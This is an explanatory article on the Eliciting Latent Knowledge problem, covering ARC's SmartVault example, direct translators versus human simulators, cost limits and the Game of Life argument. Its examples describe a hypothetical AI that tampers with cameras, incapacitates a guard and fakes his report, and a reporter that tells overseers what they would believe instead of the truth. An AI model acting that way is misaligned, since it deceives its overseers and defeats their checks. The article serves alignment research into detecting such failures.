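# When a model's knowledge cannot be cheaply or uniquely translated into human concepts

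## The task of eliciting a model's knowledge, and what counts as a counterexample

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The task is to train a system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the term in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes the problem and a series of possible solutions, and gives a reason why each solution can fail.

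Any solution has to map the variables an AI system uses to model the world to the concepts people use to ask questions about it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, identifies learning this mapping as the core difficulty. Many proposals assume that the mapping exists and that a trained component could learn it and run it with modest computation, but neither assumption is guaranteed.

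### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to work out how to use them against a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People rate forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast footage the second model rates highest.

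The search therefore selects for good footage, which a plan can produce even if the diamond is missing. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or show the camera a picture of an untouched room. More cameras, or a guard who walks in and looks, would help for a while. But Christiano and colleagues count the guard as one more sensor, because in the case that worries them, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

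If a plan involves planting a fake and the predictor correctly forecasts the resulting footage, something in the predictor's computation must reflect the fake. ARC therefore proposes attaching a *reporter*, a further output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is "no", the owner can reject the plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

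The obvious way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and label the right answers. We would train the reporter on these easy scenes and hope that it also answers honestly about the hard ones.

### Two reporters with the same training record

To see how this could go wrong, ARC supposes, for simplicity, that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows, each pointing from one variable to another that depends on it. For example, "a robber enters" might point to "the diamond moves", which might point to the colours of certain pixels. The net gives the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities across all the variables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. Running the net forwards is easy, because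 it only requires drawing a value for each variable in turn, starting at the top. Reasoning back from an observation to its causes can be extremely hard, because it requires finding the best explanation of the observation.

The predictor sets the early footage and the actions to their known values, infers the probabilities of everything else, and computes P(later footage | early footage, actions). The people who label the training data also have a Bayes net, with its own variables. The two sets of variables may not correspond in any obvious way, which ARC calls an *ontology mismatch*.

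One possible reporter is the *direct translator*, which converts the values the predictor has computed into values for the human variables and answers from those. In ARC's illustration, the human net has a single variable for where the diamond is ("in the vault", "in a robber's pack", "out of the country"), while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator searches the points for the diamond, then looks up which human category its location falls under.

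An alternative reporter, the *human simulator*, extracts only the actions and the footage, including the forecast footage, and computes what a person would conclude from seeing them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares it with the direct translator on two worlds with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and both reporters answer that it is on the pedestal. In the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

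No such pair appears in the training data, because the training scenes are the ones that people understand. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training process has no evidence for preferring the honest one. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores higher than the honest reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses Bayes nets as a test case because the case could arise and is easy to reason about, though ARC does not believe that trained networks are Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be odd for a training method to work on a messy real network but fail on something this tidy. The rules of ARC's later contest, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, mention other test cases, including a predictor that makes deductions from premises generated by a neural network.

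### Builder and breaker

ARC's method is a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*, with one researcher usually playing both roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside, in which the strategy might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The strategy is rejected unless the builder can show that this story is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the builder shows either, the breaker has to find another story.

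After the baseline fails, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and supply the labels, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets training questions wrong.

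The breaker responds with a reporter that does the best inference it can with human concepts, and so checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels and fails only later, when a plan exploits something entirely missing from the human model of the world. For example, an unknown fact about transistors might let a harmless-looking sequence of actions corrupt the camera's memory.

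The builder then uses AI assistants to teach people about transistors and anything else the predictor has learned. The breaker responds that gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may reach some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

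### The cost requirement

That last reply defeats the builder only because ARC also limits how much extra computation a solution may use. The formal problem statement starts from an *unaligned benchmark*: the architecture, measure of error (the *loss*) and training procedure that a developer would use if they weren't trying to get honest answers. A solution must modify this system so that it can also answer questions. The modified system must take about as much computation to train as the benchmark, run in about the same time, and do its original job about as well when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs. Within these limits, the system must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

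The requirement exists because, if the honest system costs far more than the alternative, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy the alternative. It also has a large effect on which cases count as failures. A perfectly accurate translator doesn't qualify if finding it or running it would take too much computation. Someone content with slow and expensive audits of a few important decisions could therefore disregard some of ARC's counterexamples, but not a case in which no translator exists at all.

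### Why every possible case

The breaker does not have to show that a failure is likely. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that the failures it describes could happen, and it places the burden of proof on the builder. Some of these failures are exotic, such as tiny machines that dismantle the room and fake the result of any experiment someone might run there. A later post from the center, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, calls even exotic counterexamples extremely valuable for this kind of search.

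Christiano and colleagues set the bar this high because they fear that a method which works on systems of roughly human ability will break soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think the harder problem may be easier to work on, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder argues that a strategy will probably work and must state the assumptions that make a given counterexample improbable. The essay offers this version in response to the kind of objection that a method which disregards probability is a poor guide to engineering.

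That seems right. In ARC's own version, a surviving counterexample shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work. How often trained networks resemble the counterexample is an empirical question, and ARC concedes in its contest rules that such situations may never come up in practice.

ARC thought the game might be winnable, and in 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible. ARC's contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and ARC gave prizes to 32 of them, though a proposal could earn a prize just by forcing the breaker to add a new assumption to defeat it. By 2026 ARC's main effort had moved to finding mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour, which derive that behaviour from the networks' workings. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman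 AI makes its work obsolete.

### When a wrong answer counts

Not every wrong answer defeats a strategy. The breaker has to make a case for each of the following:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict what people would say about more or less any hypothetical case, since that fixes what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete, and the situation is a central example of the concept in question.
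- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The typical sign is that it correctly forecasts the observable consequences of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place.

The second test excludes questions that have no definite answer in human concepts. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs has clearly committed robbery. It is not clearly robbery if a process replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, and ARC would not penalize a strange answer about that case. ARC limits the task to *crisp* questions, whose answers would be obvious to a person who understood what had happened, even if that person could not follow the events that led up to it.

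The third test matters most and is the hardest to define. Christiano and colleagues list informal criteria, including those below, that together strongly suggest a model knew the correct answer when the reporter gave a wrong one, but they don't define knowledge. Call the fact in question Z, the reporter's answer A, and the correct answer A′. The question must clearly be about Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples, and A and A′ must differ by much more than any uncertainty about Z or vagueness in its definition. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must fully understand how people talk about Z, and it must answer correctly where people can judge Z for themselves, at least if correct answers reduce its loss.

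The remaining criteria concern the computation. Suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the camera, and the picture on the screen lacks a faint flicker that the room's lamps produce. No viewer would notice the difference, but the predictor forecasts footage without the flicker and gets a lower loss as a result.

Z, the presence of the screen, matters to the predictor's job because the best forecast would have been different without the screen. The computation must also contain a feature that reliably correlates with the screen, and this correlation must be part of what causes the predictor to forecast well. Finally, the feature must be at work on this occasion, meaning that the forecast scores well because there is a screen and would have scored badly if there had been none.

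*Is ELK enough?* raises an objection based on a plan that permanently tampers with the camera, after which the diamond may or may not leave the vault. The essay claims that a competent but "lazy" predictor could lead even a direct translator to say "yes, it is in the vault" in every such case, because the predictor has stopped tracking the real diamond. This would not be a counterexample under ARC's criteria. Once the camera is cut off, the footage no longer depends on where the diamond is, so the predictor can forecast it without any feature that tracks the diamond. Such a predictor contains no answer for a reporter to extract. It does still need to represent the tampering, including whether the camera shows the real room, and the owner could ask about that.

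ARC does not intend the criteria as necessary conditions, and it relies on human judgment where they leave doubt. This is reasonable while the failures are blatant, but less so in harder cases, because the criterion about features doesn't limit how complicated a feature may be. The feature could be one number or an intricate function of everything the predictor computes.

### Looking inside a network

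A real neural network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers who study the insides of networks use *feature* in a narrower sense than ARC's criterion does, to mean a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. In that case, a suitable weighted sum of the activations rises when the property is present. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read such a property from the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of features without anyone choosing the properties in advance, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from it.

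In the easiest case that Christiano and colleagues describe, a single neuron holds the predictor's estimate of whether the diamond is in the room, so we can read the estimate from that neuron. In their hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself.

Probes also allow a small-scale test of the baseline strategy of training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Using the language models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, they compared it with methods that use no labels, and with combinations of the two, on harder material including solutions to mathematics problems, possibly malicious computer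 commands, and politicians' claims. No method was reliable on all of it. Most picked up whichever property stood out most in the activations, which for the political claims was the speaker's political leaning rather than whether the claim was true.

This failure is simpler than the human simulator, since a probe that tracks political leaning instead of truth is not modelling anyone's beliefs. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic. But they could detect the failure only because they had the correct labels. An overseer who used such a probe because they lacked labels would have no similar check.

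## What direct translation is and three ways it can fail

In the SmartVault example, the direct translator turns the predictor's record of what is at each point (x, y, z) into a value for the human variable "where the diamond is". In general, suppose the predictor's variables are z₁, …, zₙ and the human's are h₁, …, hₘ. A direct translator is a set of functions f₁, …, fₘ, where fⱼ takes the values of some of the predictor's variables and returns a value for hⱼ.

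If the predictor is uncertain, the translator adds up probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives the diamond a 50 per cent chance of being at one point in the vault, 20 per cent at another, and 30 per cent at a point abroad. The translated answer is a 70 per cent chance that the diamond is in the vault.

Christiano and colleagues call the function for the diamond's location simple. It is simple for a fixed region like the vault, which can be defined by a list of boundaries. The value "in a robber's pack" is harder to compute. A pack moves, so the translator has to find it before checking whether the diamond is inside. Whether the person carrying it is a robber depends on what that person has done or means to do, which can't be determined from any single point in space. So even this function needs some account of what packs and robbers are, in terms of what is at each point.

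### Two correspondences joined through the world

Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why we should expect such functions to exist. They reason informally that the predictor's net makes good predictions, so its variables presumably correspond in some way to things in the world, and that the same holds for the human net. Direct translation goes from the predictor's variables to the world, and then from the world to the human net's variables. For example, "diamond at (2, 1, 1)" corresponds to a diamond in a certain place, and a diamond in that place corresponds to the value "in the vault" in the human net.

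This picture suggests what would make a translation correct, but it gives no way to compute one, because nobody can write down either correspondence. Some theorems describe when two good models of the world must share concepts, but ARC's picture doesn't depend on any of them.

We might try to test the translation by comparing predictions with each other instead of with the world. We could let the predictor work out what happens next from its current state and then translate the result, or we could translate the current state and let the human net work out what happens next. If the translation is right, we might expect the same answer both ways.

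The human net can be wrong. Suppose a pattern of memory accesses will corrupt the camera, for reasons no person understands. Predicting and then translating gives "the camera is corrupted", but translating and then predicting with the human net gives "the camera is working". The translation is accurate in both cases, and the mismatch comes from the human net. Training the map to remove such mismatches would therefore favour maps that reproduce human mistakes.

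ARC says its research doesn't need a general definition yet, because the breaker can use cases where it is clear what the direct translator should answer. ARC builds such a case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. If a strategy survived every clear case, researchers could then look for cases where the right answer is unclear. Christiano and colleagues think a better philosophical account of the correspondence might lead to a solution, but they don't know whether a solution requires one.

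This is a good reason to reject strategies even if we haven't defined translation, but it isn't a reason to believe that any particular trained network has a correct translation.

### Long, slow or not unique

Even when a predictor represents the facts we care about, direct translation can fail because the translator takes too many bits to describe, because it takes too long to run, or because no single map is correct. Each problem can happen without the others.

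In this example, the translator's only problem is that it takes a long description. Suppose the predictor labels places with 2²⁰ (about a million) code numbers instead of coordinates. Half of the codes stand for places inside the vault, assigned without a pattern. To tell whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator needs a table with one bit for each code. The table is about a million bits long and can't be shortened much, because there is no pattern to exploit. But running the translator takes a single lookup, and the correct answer is never in doubt, because every code stands for one place.

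A translator can be simple and unambiguous but still too slow to use. Suppose a display on the vault shows the product of two large secret primes, and the owner asks for the smaller one. The translator reads a variable that holds the product. The rule "factor the number and report the smaller factor" is very short, and there is exactly one right answer. But if the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

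The difficulty here depends on which of the predictor's variables the translator reads. If the predictor computed the product by multiplying the primes, it held both primes at an earlier step, and a translator that reads that step can copy the smaller one.

Sometimes no single map is correct. Suppose a sealed box holds two coins, and people only ever see a counter on the lid that shows the number of heads. The human net has variables for "the first coin" and "the second coin", and the predictor has variables A and B. In both nets, each coin has an even chance of being heads, and the counter shows the total.

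We could translate A as the first coin and B as the second, or the other way round. Both maps are trivial to describe and run, and both preserve every probability in the human net. But if A is heads and B is tails, they give opposite answers to "is the first coin heads?"

If "first" means the coin that Ann dropped in first, then what Ann did determines which map is right, as in ARC's picture. If nothing connects the word to one coin rather than the other, neither map is the correct one. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that translation between whole languages is indeterminate in a related way.

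A human variable might also have no clear counterpart in the AI system's model. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on miasma, a supposed poisonous vapour, while their AI system models viruses.

More memory helps with a long translator and faster computers help with a slow one, but neither can settle which coin is the first. ARC would not count either answer about the coins as a failure, because the question isn't crisp. Rival maps would be a serious problem for ARC if they disagreed about a question like whether the diamond is in the room.

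### Absolute and relative cost

A million-bit table is large for one question but very small next to a predictor that takes a trillion bits to describe. The predictor must also contain some of the table's information already, because it has to distinguish the codes for places the camera can see from the codes for places it can't in order to forecast the footage.

The same is true of running time. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question might require looking at many of them. At a billion variables per second, reading them all once would take nearly three hours. But the predictor already had to compute those values, so one more pass might add little to the total running time.

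Christiano drew this distinction in a reply to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski had taken "arbitrarily complex" to mean complex relative to the predictor, and had argued that ELK would be intractable if the correct translation could be that complex. Christiano replied that the translator could be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but he didn't think it could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. For example, it might always have 0.1 per cent of the predictor's complexity. It would then grow without limit as the predictor grew, but learning the two together might be only slightly harder than learning the predictor alone.

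His reason is that a predictor that knows a fact, in the sense of using it to get a lower loss, must already contain some machinery that deals with the fact. Christiano therefore sees some hope for a bound of roughly this form:

complexity of translator ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that does this work + a term that depends only on the human's model

He hopes this is true but doesn't prove it. The primes example shows how the definition of knowledge helps. A predictor might forecast the display by copying the product from earlier footage, without ever using the primes. In Christiano's sense, it then doesn't know the primes, so there is nothing to elicit. A translator that recovered them would need far more computation than the predictor, but this wouldn't violate the bound.

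A more general argument also suggests a bound like this on description length. Suppose somebody had an exact definition of correct translation that a computer could check. We could then write a program that contains the predictor, the human net and the definition, and searches for a map that satisfies the definition. This program would itself describe the translator, and only the predictor's share of its length would grow with the predictor. But the argument depends on a definition that ARC doesn't have. The search could also take much longer than training the predictor did, so a short description of this kind wouldn't make the translator quick to find or use.

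ARC cares about relative resource use because its requirement compares the honest system with the unaligned benchmark. The translator's absolute complexity matters for a different reason. The human simulator has to contain the human net, a way of doing inference in it and a way to extract the observations, and none of this gets more complex when the predictor does. So if we try to avoid the human simulator by penalizing complex reporters, the penalty favors the translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator, whose complexity is fixed.

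Suppose, for illustration, that the translator always takes 0.1 per cent as many bits as the predictor, and the human simulator takes 100 million bits. The penalty favours the translator while the predictor is smaller than 100 billion bits, and the human simulator above that size. Training then selects the human simulator, even though the translator is still small compared with the predictor and we could easily run it. This is ARC's counterexample to penalizing complexity. A reporter that handles only one narrow kind of question needs a shorter translator, but the penalty still favours the human simulator once the predictor is large enough.

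Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing running time. The human simulator has to infer causes from the footage, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This advantage might grow with the predictor. But it doesn't help if the training questions require only easy inference, or if the hard ones are too hard for both reporters, as decoding a well-encrypted message would be. They leave open whether a clever choice of questions could make the advantage large enough.

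They say the reporter typically seems to be much less complex than the predictor. In their hardest cases, the translation is more complex than the predictor, so the reporter could create the structure researchers are looking for. Finding that structure would then be poor evidence that the predictor contains it.

### Linear ontology translation

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) define translation exactly for one special case. They want to learn a person's values from their feedback on an AI system, even when the person misunderstands what the system did.

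Let ξ be a *trajectory*, a complete sequence of states and actions. The person has a finite list of features, and the vector λ(ξ) gives the true strength of each one in ξ, including any that the person couldn't work out. The AI model has its own vector of feature strengths, λ̂(ξ), which in practice would be its activations. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ such that

Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible trajectory ξ.

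In other words, each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's features, and the weights are the same for every trajectory.

Whether such a matrix exists depends on how the model stores its information. Suppose the diamond can be at position 1, 2 or 3 along a corridor, and only position 2 is inside the vault. If the model has a separate number for each position, equal to 1 where the diamond is and 0 elsewhere, then "in the vault" is the second number. If the model stores the position as a single number x, then "in the vault" has to be 0 when x is 1, 1 when x is 2, and 0 when x is 3. No multiple of x plus a constant does this, because the three points don't lie on a straight line. A slightly more complicated function of x would work, so a direct translator can be easy to build even when no linear one exists.

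In general, any linear relation among the model's vectors must also hold among the human's. If some weighted sum of λ̂(ξ) over several trajectories is zero, the same weighted sum of λ(ξ) must be zero too. So if two trajectories differ in a human feature, the model must represent them differently. This is a strong requirement when the feature is hard to detect. Lang and Forré's example is whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. A model that can't tell whether it is true has no exact translation for that feature. They therefore assume that the model is very capable, and also that it represents human concepts linearly.

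To support the second assumption, they cite earlier findings that some concepts are represented linearly, and they point to sparse autoencoders as something close to an explicit Ψ. The match is not exact because a typical sparse autoencoder also sets negative feature strengths to zero, which is a nonlinear step.

Their method needs Ψ to exist, but nobody has to find it. They assume the value a person places on a trajectory is a weighted sum of the human features, R · λ(ξ). If Ψ exists, this equals (ΨᵀR) · λ̂(ξ), which is a weighted sum of the model's features. We could therefore try to learn those weights from feedback without listing the person's concepts.

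But feedback depends on what the person believes happened. In one of their examples, an evaluator judges code by whether it has a security flaw, whether it has a syntax error, how simple it is, and whether it is valid. One block of code has true feature strengths (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator misses the flaw and believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). In ELK's terms, a direct translator would report the true strengths, while a human simulator would report the ones the evaluator believes.

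To learn the right weights from such feedback, Lang and Forré need another version of the model whose internal representation contains the evaluator's mistakes, so that the same Ψ turns that representation into the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest prompting the model to think like a human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments on it. The evaluator must also notice security flaws in at least some code, because otherwise the feedback could fit a set of values that rewards those flaws.

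If an exact linear translation exists, applying it is unlikely to require too much computation. With 100 human features and 10,000 activations, Ψ has a million entries, so applying it takes about a million multiplications, which is very little for a model with billions of parameters. But the definition takes λ as given for every possible trajectory, including those that no person understands. In the two-coin example, λ would already have to specify which coin is the first.

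## Models that describe the world in finer or unfamiliar terms

How long a translator has to be depends on how the predictor's variables differ from the human ones. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of difference.

The predictor might use finer variables than people do. People think of a room in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the predictor might represent only atoms and empty space. The same mismatch could occur at a more fundamental level, if physicists use the standard model of particle physics and the predictor uses vibrating strings.

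The predictor might instead use higher-level variables that people have no concepts for. ARC imagines a system that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, with no variable for what any individual wants or believes. Those principles still have consequences for individuals, so the system should be able to predict what a given person will say. But a translator that reports what the person believes must infer this from variables that don't refer to the person.

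ARC worries most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's variables are neither the parts of familiar things nor summaries of them. Such a mismatch is inherently hard to illustrate. The predictor might mix rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about particular objects, or it might rely on many correlations that capture real regularities but don't form a hierarchy. ARC's most concrete example is the inside of a large language model, where researchers recognize only some of the structure. ARC thinks these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet. It also thinks some of their reasoning may have no short explanation, and that the models may become harder to understand as they surpass human ability.

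ARC thinks a clean physical mismatch is unlikely, but it would be a favourable case if it happened. People already know how to work out what familiar things consist of, as when they explained heat by the motion of molecules. Human science might therefore keep up with what models learn through gradient descent, and a suitable training penalty could probably pick out the right translation.

This leaves a gap in ARC's argument, because it doesn't expect the physical cases it can analyse precisely and can barely describe the cases it fears. Its main reason for taking messy mismatches seriously is that nobody knows enough to rule them out, and it grants that more optimistic accounts are also plausible.

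### How a predictor could come to use unfamiliar variables

People change their understanding of the world through experiments and arguments that somebody can follow. These changes don't correspond step by step to the adjustments gradient descent makes to a network, so there is no particular reason for the two processes to reach the same knowledge with equal ease. Either could be easier for a given piece of knowledge.

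If prediction is much easier to learn than explanation in much of biology, as in ARC's protein-folding example, biologists might do best by training large networks, and might know little about those networks except that they predict well. ARC presents this only as plausible. A builder could rule out this possibility by showing that people with AI assistants can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources, but ARC doesn't know how a builder would show this.

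The builder can try to let people directly use what gradient descent finds. A speculative method called *imitative generalization* searches over possible changes to the human net. For each change, a trained model forecasts what people would predict if they accepted it. The search picks the change that gives the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. We hope the chosen change adds facts about transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

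The net that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People using it could forecast the footage very well without knowing whether the diamond is in the room. Instead, the net might still have a variable called "diamond" that now stands for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

Christiano and colleagues still see hope for solving this problem. They compare it to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our own world, and enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves walking around. Discovering the simulation's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of the code correspond to tables and people might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. ARC isn't satisfied with this hope and wants a procedure that would recognize the right match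 for any neural net, even if the procedure were too slow to run in practice.

### Why a preference for short descriptions can select the human simulator

Penalizing long descriptions favours the direct translator only while its length, T, is below the human simulator's length, H. The translator can be shorter because it only specifies what each human concept corresponds to in the predictor's terms, whereas the human simulator contains the whole human net, including how every variable depends on the others. But H stays fixed as the predictor grows, so the penalty selects the human simulator if T grows past H.

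Each layer of abstraction between the two models adds to T. To count the people in a room, a translator that works from a model of rigid bodies has to identify which bodies are people. If the predictor uses molecules, the translator also has to identify which molecules make up each body. Atoms add another layer, and fields add one more.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let H be 100 million bits. Suppose the translator takes 20 million bits to count people from rigid bodies, and each further layer adds 30 million. Its length is then 50 million bits for molecules, 80 million for atoms and 110 million for fields. The penalty favours the translator until the predictor switches to fields.

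An earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, describes a closely related case, in which the simplest way to translate from the AI system's model to the human model uses the observations. The AI system's model generates footage, and the reporter works out which states of the human model could have produced it. A human simulator does the same, and it gives wrong answers whenever the footage is misleading.

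The weak point is the assumption that the layers keep adding up. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't realistic and that it can't continue without limit, since the physical world has only finite complexity. Only a handful of layers separate people from fields. Some layers may also add much more to the translator's length than others, since specifying which atoms form a molecule seems much easier than specifying which molecules form a person. Whether T ever exceeds H for real physics therefore depends on numbers that nobody has. ARC replies that other kinds of mismatch could lengthen the translator too, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

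### The Game of Life example

ARC's most precise version of the argument uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Its world is a grid of cells, each of them live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. The grid changes one step at a time:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

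In the example, the predictor has learned these rules and assigns a probability to each possible history of the whole grid. When an observation arrives, the predictor discards the histories that don't fit it and rescales the others so that their probabilities add up to 1.

The human observers can't see cells. They see only how many live cells there are in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they infer objects from changes in these counts. For instance, a difference of five that travels across the grid suggests a small moving object. Their model of the world is a list of objects:

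| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Share of steps on which Active produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Changes size unpredictably | None (it forms in collisions) |
| Stable | Varies | Motionless | 10% |
| A | 4 | Motionless | 5% |
| B | 3 | Shifts to and fro | 3% |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | 1% |
| D | 5 | Travels diagonally, at speed 1 | 2% |
| E | 13 | Travels horizontally or vertically, at speed 2 | 0.1% |

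"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for anything the observers can't identify. D is a *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The observers know nothing about its cells, but they can predict that a D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34. They reason as the predictor does, but with histories of objects instead of cells, and they give a low probability to any history in which an object departs from its usual behaviour.

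Every question has the form "what is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?" The direct translator has a lookup function that returns the pattern of cells for each object. It goes through the predictor's histories and adds up the probabilities of those that contain the pattern at the right place and time:

translator's answer = sum of P(history), over histories that contain the pattern

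The human simulator works out what the observers would see in each history and what they would conclude from it:

simulator's answer = sum of P(history) × P_human(object is there | counts in that history), over all histories

The direct translator and the human simulator can give different answers. Suppose only two histories fit the observations. In one, with probability 60 per cent, a glider crosses the grid. In the other, with probability 40 per cent, a machine built from cells changes the counts exactly as a glider would. The observers have never imagined such a machine, so they would be 99 per cent sure of a glider in either case. The direct translator would give the probability of a glider as 60 per cent, and the human simulator would give it as 99 per cent.

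Christiano and colleagues assume that it takes few bits to describe how to check a grid for a pattern, read off the counts, or check a history for an object. The difference in length between the two reporters then depends mainly on the lengths of the translator's lookup function and the observers' model of how objects behave.

Suppose the objects get bigger. A moving object with 13 cells needs an entry for its size, its behaviour and its origin. A moving object with a million cells needs the same entries, with a few more digits for the size. ARC therefore assumes that the human model grows *sublinearly*, meaning more slowly than in proportion to the number of cells. The lookup function has to contain the whole pattern, so it grows linearly. If the objects are large enough, the lookup function can become longer than the human model. (ARC makes a parallel argument about running time.)

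Suppose the human model takes 1,000,000 bits. An object that fills a 1,000 by 1,000 square with no regularity takes one bit per cell to describe, so its pattern also takes 1,000,000 bits. A 500 by 500 pattern takes 250,000 bits, so a penalty on length favours the translator. A 2,000 by 2,000 pattern takes 4,000,000 bits, so the penalty strongly favours the human simulator.

One proposal in ARC's contest tries to avoid this by training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and updating the reporter a little each time. The shortest reporter for a very simple predictor may be honest, and small updates might then keep it honest.

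The counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's account of the contest is a predictor that models the Game of Life with gliders and then starts to model it with cells as well. It might average the two forecasts, giving the cell-based one very little weight at first. Even then, the translator needs a whole new part to read the cells. If that part is longer than a human simulator, training may add a human simulator for the cells instead. The reporter would then answer honestly or imitate people depending on whether the information was in the glider model or the cell model.

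### When the pattern can be compressed

The illustration assumes that no program much shorter than the pattern can print it. If the 1,000 by 1,000 pattern instead repeated a single 10 by 10 tile, 100 bits would describe the tile and a short instruction would set the number of repeats. An object a thousand times wider would take only a few more bits. The linear growth therefore holds for a list of cells, but not for every way of specifying an object.

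Objects in Life can carry a lot of arbitrary information, though they can't be completely random, because a random square of cells soon falls apart. A 2 by 2 square of live cells, called a *block*, never changes if nothing disturbs it, and blocks with two dead cells between them don't disturb one another. If we divide a 4,000 by 4,000 area into a million 4 by 4 tiles, and toss a coin for each tile to decide whether to put a block in its top left corner, the resulting pattern never changes and takes about a million bits to describe. So the length of the description can still grow linearly with the area, at one bit for every 16 cells.

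It is harder to explain why the observers would have a word for that exact arrangement. They need words for things that recur, and a million coin tosses will essentially never come out the same way twice, so if a pattern that large does recur, it must have a cause.

One possible cause is that the rules tend to produce the pattern from random starting grids, as they produce gliders. The pattern then has a short description, as a particular entry in the list of objects that appear most often when the rules are run on many random grids. If each run yields one object and this one appears 0.1 per cent of the time, at most a thousand objects are that common, so about 10 bits are enough to identify the entry. In ARC's table, Active emits E on 0.1 per cent of steps. Taken literally, the example is therefore about objects that have short descriptions, however many cells they contain.

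Alternatively, the starting grid may contain many copies of the pattern, or something that makes copies of it. The predictor then has to store the pattern, or a recipe for it, to predict well. A translator that can read the predictor's parameters could refer to the stored version instead of repeating the pattern.

So the length argument is weak against an ideal penalty, which would penalize a reporter by the length of the shortest program that does its job. It is much stronger against penalties that developers could use in practice. ARC's own sketch penalizes the sum of the reporter's squared parameters. Under that penalty, it would help a network little that some enormous simulation could rediscover the pattern, because the network would have to run the simulation. A reporter that has to answer quickly would probably need to store the pattern.

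Christiano and colleagues suggest using compressibility during training. The reporter would specify a few facts about a concept, and a search would fill in the rest. If the predictor's variables describe quarks, the reporter might specify only that diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, found in the earth's mantle, hard and sparkly. The search would look for a function of those variables that fits this description, and the other facts people know about diamonds could be used to check the result.

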